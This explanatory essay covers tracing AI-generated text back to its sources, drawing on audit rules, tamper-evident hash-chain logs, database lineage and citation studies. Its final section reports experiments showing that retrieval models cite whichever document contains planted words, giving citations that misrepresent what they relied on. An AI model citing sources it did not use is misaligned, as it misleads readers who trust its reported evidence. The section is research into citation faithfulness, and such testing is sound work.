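*Preserving Attribution and Accountability in AI-Scale Systems* (2026), published in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, extends the concern from single texts to whole bodies of information. Debates about accountability for AI usually assume that people can find out who said what, but the paper argues that this depends on fragile arrangements. The information may survive as automated systems copy, alter and recombine it, but it becomes harder to work out who made each claim and when.

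Dates limit which texts could have derived from which others. If the bus company issued its press release on Monday and the *Courier* printed the figure on Tuesday, the release can't have come from the story. Once an aggregator has rewritten both and replaced their dates with the date of the rewrite, readers can no longer make that inference. They may then take the company's figure for something that reporters found out and the company later confirmed.

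The paper proposes a framework called BlockClaim, which is meant to preserve a record of who made each claim and the order in which claims appeared, without a central authority. By design, it leaves courts, institutions and readers to decide whether a claim is true, with a stable history to work from. A dated entry can show that a claim existed by a certain day, but not that nobody had made it earlier, perhaps in a document that never entered the system.

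The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements of how fast authorship disappears, or of how much AI copying speeds this up. The irrigation figures that Puy and colleagues studied show that human authors can lose the origin of a number without help from machines. The process is therefore real, but how much AI adds to it is still a matter of judgment.

Zhao, Li and Zhang (2026) argue in *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use* that a model compresses many people's experience into a neat answer, so users can't see the sources, the conditions under which the advice holds or the failures behind it. They recommend logs, version control and a way to roll back changes, on theoretical grounds. *Trustworthy Provenance for Big Data Science* (2025) lists everyday problems that arise when researchers keep poor records of their data. They use an outdated version without realising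 it, or can't judge whether a dataset is valid because they can't tell who created it or what software altered it.

### Professions that don't rely on memory

Long before language models, some professions began requiring a record of the evidence behind their work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, and its *AS 1215* sets out what those firms must document. An audit file must show what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded, along with who did the work, who reviewed it and when. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job must be able to understand all of this from the file.

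Auditors must document their work in considerable detail. An auditor who tests a sample of invoices might record that she took every fortieth one from the sales journal for October to December, starting with number 452, so that anyone could pull out the same invoices. She must also keep information that contradicts her final conclusion on a significant issue, which someone assembling the evidence afterwards would be tempted to leave out.

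The PCAOB gave its reasons when it adopted the standard in 2004. Spoken explanations of past work take time and are sometimes inaccurate. The staff who know what was done may leave. And when a file contains nothing about an important procedure, a reviewer has reason to doubt that anyone carried it out. The Board had first proposed a stronger rule, borrowed from California, under which missing documentation creates a presumption that the auditor didn't do the work. It dropped the presumption after commenters raised fears about the effect on court cases.

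The rule for gaps discovered later in audit documentation remained demanding. The firm must show, with other persuasive evidence, that it did enough work and reached appropriate conclusions. An oral explanation isn't enough by itself, though it can clarify written evidence. So auditors may reconstruct their reasons afterwards, but only if they have evidence beyond their own memory.

The standard also restricts late additions. Auditors must finish their procedures before they release the report, and then have 14 days to assemble the final file, which they keep for seven years. After the 14 days they may not remove anything, and anything they add must carry the date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason for adding it. PCAOB (2024) shortened the limit from 45 days. The change applied to the largest firms first, and to the rest for financial years beginning on or after 15 December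 2025. Bramwell, in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*, reports that the shorter period leaves less opportunity for improper changes, and that electronic files have made the work faster.

Auditors raised the objection that Gärdenfors had raised about beliefs. They said that writing down every conversation and passing conclusion would be costly and would make their files thicker but no better. The PCAOB replied that auditors need to document the procedures they perform and the conclusions they finally reach, but can leave out the ideas they had on the way. The council could do the same by logging which passages the model received and which sentence went into the briefing, without keeping the discarded drafts.

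The Board drew on a roundtable, its staff's advice and 38 comment letters. These are good evidence of what experienced people worry about, but they don't measure how often later reconstruction goes wrong.

Drug manufacturers follow a stricter rule about timing. Regulators summarize their expectations for data as ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. "Contemporaneous" means that workers record each step when they perform it, which US rules require in drug manufacturing. Someone who fills in the temperature log at the end of a shift may write down what the temperature ought to have been. If a worker misses an entry, good practice is to add it marked as late, with the date she wrote it and an explanation, and to leave the earlier entries readable.

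### What the law requires people to log

Few laws require anything like this for AI-generated text. IETF's *VAP Framework* (2026), an Internet-Draft with no official standing, proposes verifiable records of automated decisions. It cites existing rules as examples of similar requirements, including SEC Rule 17a-4, on the records that US brokers must keep, 21 CFR Part 11, the US drug regulator's rule on electronic records, and UN Regulation 157, on automated driving. These rules cover particular industries. A bank may have to keep the message in which a broker recommended a share, but that doesn't oblige anyone to link each claim in the message to a source.

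The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a general duty. It will require developers of systems it classes as high-risk to build in automatic logging, and organisations that use those systems to keep the logs for at least six months. Its most specific logging requirements cover systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. Even these requirements are meant for tracing risks and malfunctions. An ordinary tool for drafting transport briefings would probably not count as high-risk, and a council that wanted to link each sentence to its source would have to do so voluntarily.

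### How a tamper-evident record works

Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, describes a free software library that such a council could use. It is designed for a reviewer who starts from one conclusion and wants to see the evidence beneath it. The library stores a series of *events*, each of which records one step, the person or system responsible, and links to the earlier events on which the step depended. There are six types. For the sentence about Route 9, a record might contain these:

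| Event | Type | What it records | Links to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | source | the *Courier* story | none |
| 2 | source | the *Evening Post* story | none |
| 3 | retrieval | the search that selected both stories | 1, 2 |
| 4 | inference | the model's draft | 3 |
| 5 | decision | the sentence in the final briefing | 4 |
| 6 | attestation | an official's sign-off | 5 |

The sixth type, transformation, would appear if the council's software had calculated the percentage from a spreadsheet of journey times. A reviewer who follows the links backwards from event 5 reaches the two newspaper stories. A reviewer who follows them forwards from event 1 finds every sentence that depends on the *Courier* story, which is what the council needs when the bus company withdraws its figure. The links resemble the reasons in Doyle's system, except that nothing happens automatically when a source is withdrawn.

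The attestation also names a person who has read the sentence, put her reputation behind it, and can be questioned about it, which restores what TsviBT found missing.

To make tampering visible, AuditWeave uses a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters, its *hash*. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The library computes the hash of each event from its contents, its position in the series and the hash of the event before it. For event n, in other words,

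hash(n) = H(contents of event n, n, hash(n − 1)).

Suppose an official replaces the *Courier* story in event 1 of the record with a report by the traffic office. A checker recomputes the hash of event 1, finds that it differs from the stored one, and knows which entry to look at. A more careful official would replace the stored hash as well. But event 2 contains the old hash of event 1, so the mismatch moves there, and if he repairs event 2, it moves to event 3. To hide the change, he has to recompute every hash from event 1 to the end of the record.

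To test whether the software does what this design implies, Nakrani built fresh records and damaged them at random by editing a field, swapping two events, deleting an event or inserting a forged one, with 500 trials of each. The check detected the damage in all 2,000 trials. Adding an event took about 22 millionths of a second, which is about 93 times as long as adding it to a plain list but still trivial compared with the time a language model takes to answer. Checking a record of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds.

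The author tested his own software, and he says the perfect detection rate follows from the construction. His tests do show that sealing a record adds almost no overhead, so for any step that a computer can log by itself, the burden of recording in the earlier comparison falls close to zero. He did not test whether reviewers with such a record find the evidence faster or make fewer mistakes than reviewers without one. The links in the example show which stories the search gave the model, but not whether the model used them.

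### Who keeps the record, and whether it is true

An official who controls the storage can change event 1, then recompute its hash and every later one, and the altered record will pass the check. Nakrani acknowledges this. The usual remedy is to deposit the latest hash outside the organisation's control, such as with an independent timestamping service, so that a rewritten record no longer matches the deposited hash. AuditWeave leaves this step to future work.

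An outside copy would help with another weakness of hash chains. If someone cuts off the last few events, the shorter chain is still consistent, and a checker will notice only if she already knows the original chain's length or final hash. In the example, the last event is the official's sign-off, which he may want to remove.

When the party under review keeps the record, outsiders must be able to inspect it. In financial audit, PCAOB inspectors do this, and firms that alter their files face penalties. There is much less reason to trust a company that logs its own model's work and shows the log only when it chooses.

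A record can also be intact but wrong, as *Who Wrote This?* warns about signed histories. AuditWeave assumes people record events honestly, and a false entry will pass every later check as easily as a true one. In *Linked Claims*, a draft standard for connecting claims on the web, Velez, Koinange and Long propose giving each claim its own web address so that others can attach claims about it, such as a confirmation or a dispute.

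Omissions are harder to detect than false entries. If a staff member pasted a paragraph from a consultant's email into the model's input, outside the logging system, the record would show only two newspaper stories, and the chain would still verify. The IETF draft lists completeness as a separate property to verify, alongside proof that nobody can later disown an entry. One way to test completeness would be to compare the log with an independent count, such as the model provider's tally of requests.

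These objections show that a record needs checking too, but it is still better evidence than a later reconstruction, because what people have reason to hide depends on when they write. When the official approved the briefing, he didn't know that the 18 per cent figure would cause trouble, so he had no particular motive to misreport its source until the company withdrew the figure. An automatic log written on the day of the briefing could still be false, but anyone who wanted to falsify it would have had to guess which of forty sentences people would later ask about.

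The remaining objection concerns storage and privacy. In *Toward Temporal Attribution Analytics in Dataflows*, Kosyfaki, Zhang and colleagues note that tracing provenance still takes a great deal of computing and storage after decades of research. They are discussing large flows of data, where a system may have to track huge numbers of items. Text takes much less storage. A report with a thousand claims and ten retrieved passages behind each would need 10,000 passages. At 2,000 characters each, they would take up about 20 megabytes, roughly as much as a few photographs.

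Confidentiality is the harder problem, since a log of everything a model read may contain medical notes, salaries or legal advice. AuditWeave can store the hash of a document in place of the document. Anyone who later produces the file can then prove that it is the very one that the model received, while the log itself reveals almost nothing. (Short and predictable contents are an exception. Someone who suspects that an entry hides one of a thousand possible diagnoses can hash all thousand and see which matches.)

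The drawback of this protection is that a hash can't be turned back into the document. If the council stores only hashes and the *Courier* takes its story down, the record will prove that the briefing drew on a particular file but won't show what was in it. *Trustworthy Provenance for Big Data Science* warns of the same problem with web links, which stop working as sites move or close. If a council wants to reread its evidence in ten years, it has to keep copies of the documents and protect them.

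## When a lost link can be recovered, and what AI rewriting removes

A council that kept no record of its evidence can sometimes still find out exactly where a number came from. If the number is a spreadsheet total and the spreadsheet survives, someone can add up the figures again. In other cases, searching won't recover the source. Whether it can be recovered depends on what has survived and on how the text was produced from its sources. Database researchers took up this problem in the late 1990s. Because a database query follows exact rules, they can often prove what a later search will find and what it will miss.

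### Five rows and a total

Suppose the bus company has five ticket offices and keeps their annual sales in a table.

| Row | Region | Ticket office | Sales (£ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | Station Road | 120 |
| 2 | South | Harbour | 90 |
| 3 | North | University | 200 |
| 4 | South | Market Square | 110 |
| 5 | North | Hospital | 80 |

An analyst queries a database for total sales in the north. The database selects the rows marked "North", adds up their sales and returns 400, but doesn't record which rows it used. A year later, someone who needs to know reruns the selection, gets rows 1, 3 and 5, and checks that their sales add up to 400. This fully recovers the link between the total and its source rows.

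She couldn't have done this without the query. With only the table and the total, she would have to look for rows that add up to 400, and three sets do: rows 1, 3 and 5; rows 2, 3 and 4; and rows 1, 2, 4 and 5. The query and the total alone wouldn't have been enough either. *Data Provenance* (Glavic, 2021) explains that a query can give the same result for two different databases, so in general nobody can work back from a result to its inputs without access to the inputs or some other information.

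The checker also needs the table as it was when the analyst used it. If the company has since moved the Hospital office to its southern region, the query returns 320 instead of 400, and she learns that something has changed. But if the company has corrected Station Road's sales up by 10 and University's down by 10, the query still returns 400, and she won't notice that two of her three figures differ from the ones the analyst saw.

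### What counts as the source of a result

*Efficient Row-Level Lineage Leveraging Predicate Pushdown* (Lin, 2024) defines the *lineage* of an output row as the smallest set of input rows from which the same operation still produces that row. Rows 1, 3 and 5 are the lineage of the total because the query returns 400 when run on those rows alone and a different number if any of them is missing.

The word "smallest" matters here because, as Fehrenbach and Cheney (2016) point out in *Language-integrated Provenance*, many sets of rows are enough to produce a given result, including the whole database. They count every row the database reads while producing the result, which is easier to work out but can include more rows than the result needs.

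*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) describes two narrower ideas, using an online travel site as an example. One table lists travel agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists the tours they sell. A query returns the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour. The result includes BayTours, which has one row in the agencies table and two rows in the tours table for boat tours, to Santa Cruz and Monterey. The lineage of the BayTours result is all three rows.

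Either tour would have been enough, though. *Why-provenance* records this by listing each set of rows that is enough on its own, which Cheney and colleagues call a witness. BayTours has two witnesses, its agency row with the Santa Cruz tour and its agency row with the Monterey tour. If BayTours cancels the Monterey tour, we can tell from the why-provenance, but not from the lineage alone, that the agency stays in the result. Gärdenfors's test failed on the same structure, a belief with two independent reasons.

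*Where-provenance* identifies the cell in the source table from which the database copied a value. Another agency, HarborCruz, is named in both tables. A programmer can write the query to copy the name from either the agencies table or the tours table, and the two versions give identical results on every possible database. So nobody could tell which table the name came from without seeing the query, however many results they collected.

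Some links therefore leave no mark on the output, even when every step follows exact rules. The council's sentence about Route 9 is a similar case. The *Courier* and the *Evening Post* both printed "18 per cent", so the briefing would contain the same three words whichever story the model had copied.

Other links can be recovered from less information. Cheney and colleagues report that the smallest witnesses are the same for any two queries that always give the same results. A checker who knows what a query computes can therefore work out these witnesses without its exact wording.

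Cheney, Acar and Ahmed (2008) ask in *Provenance Traces* what the fullest possible record of a query would contain. Their answer is a trace of every operation, with a label on every value, from which one can extract where-provenance and several other kinds of provenance. They don't expect large databases to keep such traces, but offer them as a way to say precisely what a simpler record leaves out. In one of their examples, a program tests whether x equals 5 and, if so, returns y + 42. In that case x contributes nothing to the number returned, but it determines which calculation runs. A passage in a model's input can affect the output in the same way. A warning that the evening figures were unreliable might lead the model to report only the morning ones, and the briefing would not mention the warning.

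### Recording the links or computing them later

Database researchers call tracking *eager* when the system stores the links as it processes the data, and *lazy* when it computes them only after somebody asks for them. Glavic notes that eager tracking is wasted effort if nobody ever asks, while a lazy system may lack information it needs when somebody does.

Eager and lazy tracking both add computing time. Fehrenbach and Cheney built eager tracking into a programming language and found that queries took between 1.25 and 7.55 times as long when they also returned lineage, and 1.5 to 2.8 times as long with where-provenance. Lin notes that with lazy tracking, a query for lineage can take hundreds of times as long as the original query, because it often has to recompute the original result and do additional work.

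A log of what was done may not be enough for lazy tracking to work. In an example of Glavic's, Bob administers the database of a bank where he has two overdrawn accounts. He runs a command that adds $10,000 to each. To hide what he is doing, he leaves his social security number out of the command and instead selects accounts with balances of −$3,030 or −$1,000 whose owners are 36 years old and live in Illinois. The bank's audit log keeps the command word for word.

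But the command changed the balances it used to select the accounts. An investigator who reruns the selection on today's table won't find Bob, whose accounts now hold $6,970 and $9,000 (or about a cent less each, after he ran another command to take the money back from every customer). She needs the table as it was just before the original command ran. Many database systems can supply it because they keep old versions of their data and a log of commands. With both, she can reconstruct the links long afterwards, even though nobody stored them at the time.

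Glavic calls such methods hybrid because they keep some information during processing and compute the rest on request. One example is PredTrace, which Lin presents. It turns the output row in question into a description, such as "region is North". It then works backwards through the query, translating the description at each step into one that applies to that step's input, until it has a description of rows in the original tables. Searching with that description returns the lineage.

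Sometimes the translation loses precision because a step has discarded something the description would need. One of Lin's test queries counts orders by priority and returns totals such as 10,594 urgent orders. It counts an order only if at least one of its items meets a condition on dates. The result contains no order numbers, so tracing the urgent total back to particular items requires a list of the orders it counted. PredTrace finds where this will happen before the query runs and saves the intermediate table at that point.

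Lin tested the system on a standard set of business queries and on 70 data-processing programs from public notebooks. With the saved tables, it returned the exact lineage. Without them, it could still return a set of rows that was certain to contain the right ones, along with some wrong ones, at an average false-positive rate as low as 6.6 per cent. This supports the hope that people can often fill in the links later, because the method needs only the original tables and a log of the queries. However, it also depends on knowing the rule for every step. Cui and Widom, in *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses*, propose storing extra tables so that a company that combines data from several sources can trace its results consistently and quickly.

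### When nobody can see inside the step

Companies also put their data through programs that are not simple queries, for example to clean up misspelt addresses. Cui and Widom (2003), in *Lineage tracing for general data warehouse transformations*, present ways to trace results back through such programs. Their procedures use whatever is known about a program's structure, and still work if nothing is known. In their method, a chain of programs saves the results needed for tracing as the data pass through it, and the tracer later goes back along the chain step by step.

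Even a little knowledge of how a program works can make its output much easier to trace. If the program is known to treat each row separately, a tracer can run it on one row at a time to find which rows produce the output in question. Without any knowledge of how the program combines its inputs, the only safe answer is that any of them may have contributed.

That answer can be correct but useless. Teoh, Gulzar and Kim (2020) criticize existing tools for treating a programmer's own functions as black boxes and treating a combined result as if it depended equally on all its inputs. In their example, a user sees a suspiciously high standard deviation (a measure of how widely numbers are spread) and wants to find the few records far from the average, but a black-box tracer returns the entire dataset.

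The same problem is worse with a language model. Suppose someone gives it the five rows of ticket sales and asks for a sentence for the annual report, and it writes, "Northern sales were strong." The sentence may rest on the three northern rows, which add up to 400, or on all five, if "strong" means strong compared with the south's 200. It may also rest on the University office's row alone, or on no row at all, since companies often call their sales strong and the model has read many annual reports. The sentence doesn't rule out any of the 31 ways to choose one or more rows from five, and there is no rule behind "strong" that a checker could rerun.

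So a later search can recover what a text came from, exactly and in a usable form, under four conditions:

- The sources survive as they stood when the writer used them.
- The checker knows which transformation produced the text.
- She can rerun the transformation or invert it, perhaps with the help of results saved partway through.
- Each part of the text depends on only a few inputs.

Failing the last condition is less serious than failing the others. The total of a million rows has an exact lineage, but a person can do little with a list that long. Someone who only wants support for a claim can ignore all four conditions.

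### How AI text fares on the four conditions

AI-generated text often draws on web pages, which their owners can edit or delete without telling anyone. Even government websites, which are among the sources a careful writer would choose, can disappear. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists added a note to *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions*, its policy memo on tracing AI text, warning that several government websites had gone offline since the memo was published and that some of its links might be broken.

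An edited page can do more harm than a deleted one. If the traffic office revises its figure from 18 to 12 per cent and overwrites the old page, a checker who follows the link a year later will think the model made a mistake or invented the number. If the page had been deleted, she would at least know that something was missing.

Pages published after the briefing can also mislead a checker. Suppose another organisation's AI tool produces an article from the council's briefing, and the *Courier* later takes its story down. A search for "Route 9" and "18 per cent" now leads to the article, which agrees with the briefing because it was based on it. The checker may mistake the article for the source, and only a reliable date would show her that it came later.

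The text of a database query contains the whole rule for the transformation, and an analyst can read conditions such as "region is North" in it. A language model's output depends on the wording of the request, the passages that a search fetched, the settings, the model's parameters and whatever a person changed afterwards. The reader of a briefing has none of these. An engineer who has all of them can run the transformation, but she can't tell how the model treats a newspaper story by reading its billions of parameters.

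Rerunning the model may not be possible. A company that downloaded the model's parameters can keep using it, but a customer who reached it over the internet depends on the provider, which may withdraw or change it. Even if the model is still available, it may produce different text, because most systems pick each fragment partly at random. Suppose a sentence has 20 fragments and the model has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the same fragment as before at each one. The chance that it repeats the whole sentence is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. Getting a different sentence from the same model and input is therefore no evidence that the original input was different. The engineer can avoid this problem if she has kept the random numbers too and runs the same software.

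Even an exact repeat would show only that this input could have produced the sentence, not which of ten passages in the input mattered. To learn that, the engineer would have to remove passages and see what changes. The engineer also couldn't invert the model to work backwards from the sentence to its input, because many different inputs can produce the same short text.

That leaves the number of inputs each part of the text depends on. Text can do better here than one might expect, as long as the checker has the source documents.

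### Quotation, compression and inference

Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TROVE*, had language models trace each sentence of a text back to specific sentences in its source documents. The texts, half in English and half in Chinese, were question-and-answer texts and summaries from three public collections. Some of the source documents were longer than 10,000 tokens (the fragments in which models process text).

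The models also had to classify each link. A *quotation* repeats all or part of the source word for word. A *compression* paraphrases or summarises one or more source sentences. An *inference* goes beyond the wording of the source by drawing a conclusion, generalising or making something more specific. A fourth class covers everything else, including sentences that contradict the source.

To make the answer key, search programs picked out likely source sentences, GPT-4o (a model from OpenAI) marked the links, and eight graduate students corrected its work and looked for sources it had missed. The students spent about 510 hours on 5,199 sentences, or almost six minutes on each, even though they had all the documents and started from GPT-4o's links. At that rate, a forty-sentence briefing would take about four hours.

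English sentences had about two source sentences on average. Chinese sentences based on a single document had seven, but they were also several times longer. So, in the students' judgment, each sentence in these texts depended on few inputs.

Zhu and colleagues gave a tenth of the material to different annotators and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on which sentences were the sources ranged from 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the language and the number of documents. Agreement on the type of link ranged from 0.49 to 0.62. A model can't be expected to match the annotators' labels much better than the annotators matched each other.

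Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best of the eleven models at finding sources, when a search had first narrowed the documents down to likely sentences. On average, 74 per cent of the source sentences it named were right, and it found 59 per cent of the source sentences in the answer key. Without the search, both figures were about 13 per cent. All these models are now old and newer ones would probably do better, but the differences between types of link are likely to last longer than the scores.

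For GPT-4o, Zhu and colleagues give the full counts of how it classified links of each type:

| True type of link | Classified correctly without a search first | Classified correctly after a search |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 72% (1,131 of 1,579) | 62% (1,042 of 1,690) |
| Compression | 63% (1,629 of 2,584) | 62% (1,600 of 2,597) |
| Inference | 26% (168 of 649) | 44% (299 of 672) |
| Other | 1 of 19 | 7 of 28 |

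The model's most common mistake was to take an inference for a compression. After a search, it did so with 311 of the 672 inferences, more than it got right. This is a serious mistake because a checker can test a compression by comparing two wordings, but to test an inference she has to judge whether the conclusion follows. A reader who is told that "the bus lanes have been a success" merely summarises a report won't look for the missing step in the argument.

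These percentages measure how accurately the model named a link's type, so they don't establish that the sources of inferences are harder to find. That still seems likely, because an inference can share very few words with its source.

The study's task was easier than the real one in two ways. The models always had the right documents, while someone holding only a finished briefing must find them first. And because the texts came from existing collections, Zhu and colleagues say that none contained the invented statements that language models sometimes produce, which have no source to find. The answer key was also made after the fact. The students marked the sentences that looked like the sources, with no record of what the writers had actually used.

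### What each rewriting takes away

A checker can trace a quotation by its distinctive wording, which rewriting gradually removes. Suppose the council holds eight reports, one for each bus route with a new lane, and every report finds that journeys became faster. The sentence in the briefing, that the lanes "have cut journey times on Route 9 by 18 per cent", fits only one of them. An assistant then shortens the briefing for the mayor and writes, "The new bus lanes have made journeys faster", which fits all eight reports, so the wording no longer shows which one it came from.

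If nothing else distinguishes the reports, a checker who names one as the source has a one in eight chance (12.5 per cent) of being right. She can improve on this only with information from outside the sentence. If she knows that the council's search tool usually lists the Route 9 report first, that report might be four times as likely to be the source as any other single report. She should then name it, which gives her a 4 in 11 chance (36 per cent) of being right. In general, her best chance of being right is the probability of the most likely source, given everything she knows.

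She may not realise how likely she is to pick the wrong report. All eight reports say that journeys became faster, so whichever she picks will seem to confirm the sentence. But only one is the source, so she will pick the wrong report seven times in eight, and she can't tell when she has.

If each detail in the sentence halves the number of candidates, the sentence has to keep three details to narrow eight candidates to one (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). These might be whether the figure came from the bus company or the traffic office, whether it covered the whole day or only the morning, and whether it was measured before or after the timetable changed. Editors cut this sort of detail when asked to shorten a text, and each one that a rewrite drops doubles the number of candidates.

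Further rewriting can't bring the information back, unless the writer returns to the sources. Suppose that next year a model turns the mayor's note into a slide, with only the note in front of it. Suppose also that somebody has a clever method for guessing the original report from the slide. Then a person who has the note can make a slide from it in the same way and apply the same method. So the note must be at least as good a starting point as the slide. In the notation of probability, if S is the source, X the note and Y a slide made from the note alone,

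P(S | X, Y) = P(S | X).

Once a checker has the note, she can learn nothing more about the source from the slide. This is true whether the writer is a person or a machine, but rewriting takes so little effort with AI that a text may be rewritten many more times.

Small losses add up quickly over repeated rewriting. If each rewriting independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the words "according to the bus company", the probability that they remain is 59 per cent after five rewritings and 35 per cent after ten. If the chance is 70 per cent each time, the probability after ten is only 3 per cent. These figures are invented, and a real text would lose some details sooner than others, so a number in a headline may last longer than everything around it.

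Losing qualifications harms support as well as reliance. "The bus lanes have made journeys faster" is a claim about particular lanes. "Bus lanes make journeys faster" is a claim about bus lanes everywhere, and eight reports from one city are weak evidence for it. A busy reader could easily miss that the rewrite dropped "the" and turned "have made" into "make". A checker who finds the old reports and sees that they are about faster journeys may still pass the sentence.

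Rewriting also makes it harder to tell whether two sources are independent. Suppose the bus company's press release misspelt the name of a street, and both newspapers copied the mistake. The shared misspelling is good evidence that they had a common source. Editors of ancient and medieval works use shared mistakes to work out which manuscripts were copied from which. A language model that summarises the two stories will probably correct the spelling without comment, which removes this evidence.

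Watermarks have a similar weakness, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that a developer builds into a model so that others can recognise its output. Paraphrasing the text, especially with another model, removes the pattern.

### What copies and text matching can restore

Plenty of text is never rewritten so heavily, and some of its links are easy to restore. In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists proposes making the simplest method available to everyone. A reader would highlight a passage on a website and see, with at most one click, where else on the internet the same words appear. The Federation calls the result "fuzzy provenance" and asks the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to issue guidance on how websites should show it.

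The Federation mainly wants to help readers judge whether a text is trustworthy and whether a machine wrote it. The same tool would often help someone looking for evidence. If a sentence in the briefing matches one in the previous week's *Courier*, the checker has a strong candidate for its source. The method works without cooperation from whoever produced the text, and search engines can already do it.

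The memo also suggests an optional measure: AI companies could let search engines index what their free models write. Each conversation would have its own web address and date, and search results would label it as a conversation with a particular model. The Federation estimates that even a service with 200 million weekly users would add only billions of conversations a year, which search engines could handle. A checker could then find that a chatbot had written a sentence a month before it appeared on a website. This would rule out the website as the chatbot's source, and might show that the page merely repeats what a model wrote.

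The records would contain only the model's answers, with personal details removed. That protects users, though perhaps not enough, since the Federation concedes that someone might guess from the answers alone who had asked. The records could help establish a sentence's origin by showing that it existed on a certain day, but they would not show what the model had relied on to write it, because they would leave out the request and any documents the user had supplied. The Federation suggests letting users choose whether to take part, and admits that this could make the matches much less reliable. Paid versions would not be included, and a council might well be using one.

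Exact matching also fails as soon as someone changes a few words, but looser methods can cope with some paraphrase. Zhu and colleagues tried several search programs, including a long-established one that looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. Its ten candidates for each sentence included 79 per cent of the true sources, but only 24 per cent of the candidates were right, so someone still has to go through them. The 79 per cent figure is probably somewhat too high, because the students who made the answer key started from candidates that this program and two others had suggested.

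Those programs were searching a handful of documents that somebody had kept. The easiest useful step for the council is therefore to save a copy of the passages that went into the model, even without a record of how the model used them. A year later, a checker can then search ten passages as they were on the day, instead of the whole internet as it is by then. She can find "18 per cent" among them in a few seconds. For a sentence such as "residents have broadly welcomed the changes", she may read all ten and find that six could have been the source.

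## Whether a supporting source shows what the text relied on

Suppose the checker searches the ten saved passages and finds "18 per cent" in the *Courier* story. She can now add an accurate footnote to the briefing citing that story. This may satisfy someone who accepts evidence found later, but someone who wants records kept will reply that the story agrees with the sentence and the model may still have got the figure somewhere else.

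They disagree about the last of Wallat and colleagues' three conditions for a faithful citation. The saved passages show that the model received the *Courier* story and that the story supports the sentence, but they don't show that the story affected the sentence.

In their example about the capital of Germany, the output looks the same whether or not the model used the page it cites. The model also has a second document, which only praises Berlin's night-life. If the model answered without using either document and then searched for one containing the word "Berlin", it might cite the second, and a reader could catch the mistake. So checking for support exposes a post-rationalised citation only when the cited document doesn't support the answer.

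Their view that citations from a later search are unfaithful "by design" is slightly too strong, since the search may happen to find the document the model used, and all three conditions would then hold. But that would be luck, because the search only compares the sentence with documents and would return the same one even if the model had never seen it.

Most work on improving citations doesn't address this problem. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, report citation quality 5.8 per cent better than the best earlier method's, but part of that score comes from a second model's judgment of whether the cited documents support the statements.

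### Planting words in the wrong document

If a model cites a document because it used it, adding irrelevant words to some other document shouldn't change the citation. Wallat and colleagues built a test on this idea, with three steps:

1. **Answer.** The model answers a question from five retrieved documents and cites them.
2. **Plant.** The researchers copy a few words from a cited statement and add them to the end of a document that the model did not cite for that statement.
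3. **Check.** They ask the question again and see whether the model now cites the altered document for the same statement.

The planted phrases were short, such as "Emperor penguin", and contain no useful information by themselves. A model that cites a document because it ends with those two words is matching words.

The model was Command R+, which Cohere had trained specifically to answer from retrieved documents. When the researchers picked the document to alter at random, the model cited it in 12 per cent of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57 per cent for documents that the model had classed as relevant but not cited, and 55 per cent for documents that it had cited for something else. These rates cover only cases in which the new answer repeated the old statement, which happened about two-thirds of the time.

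The figure of 57 per cent is the share of planted documents that one model, now old, cited in the condition where the trick worked best. It is not the share of ordinary citations that are false. Wallat and colleagues describe their experiments as limited.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. A model might cite the altered document for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so they also ran the model without those words and subtracted the second rate from the first:

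rate due to planting = P(cites the document | words planted) − P(cites the document | no words planted).

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the question was who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon unrelated to Ledger. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still in its input. A reader who followed the citation would find the words of the claim there and might well be satisfied.

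The control showed that some high rates were not due to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan planted words in documents that the answer already cited for another sentence, and counted any citation of those documents as a success. The model cited them 79 to 90 per cent of the time with the planted words and 100 per cent of the time without them, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected documents that it cited anyway. For documents that the model had not cited, the control rate was zero, because removing the words restores the original input and the model, with its randomness switched off, gives the original answer.

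The table gives the rates for those uncited documents. The first column of figures is for Qwen2.5, and the others are for three search agents that other researchers built from it using reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results.

| Collection of questions | Qwen2.5 | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
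| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (other web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

On two of the Wikipedia collections, the original model moved about one citation in seven, and on the third about one in eleven. Khan and Bhuyan don't know why the rate was so much lower on RAGTruth, but the difference means that a rate from one collection should not be treated as a general property of a model. Their figures are also far below the other study's 57 per cent, but the two studies used different models, prompts and scoring rules, so it is hard to tell what accounts for the gap.

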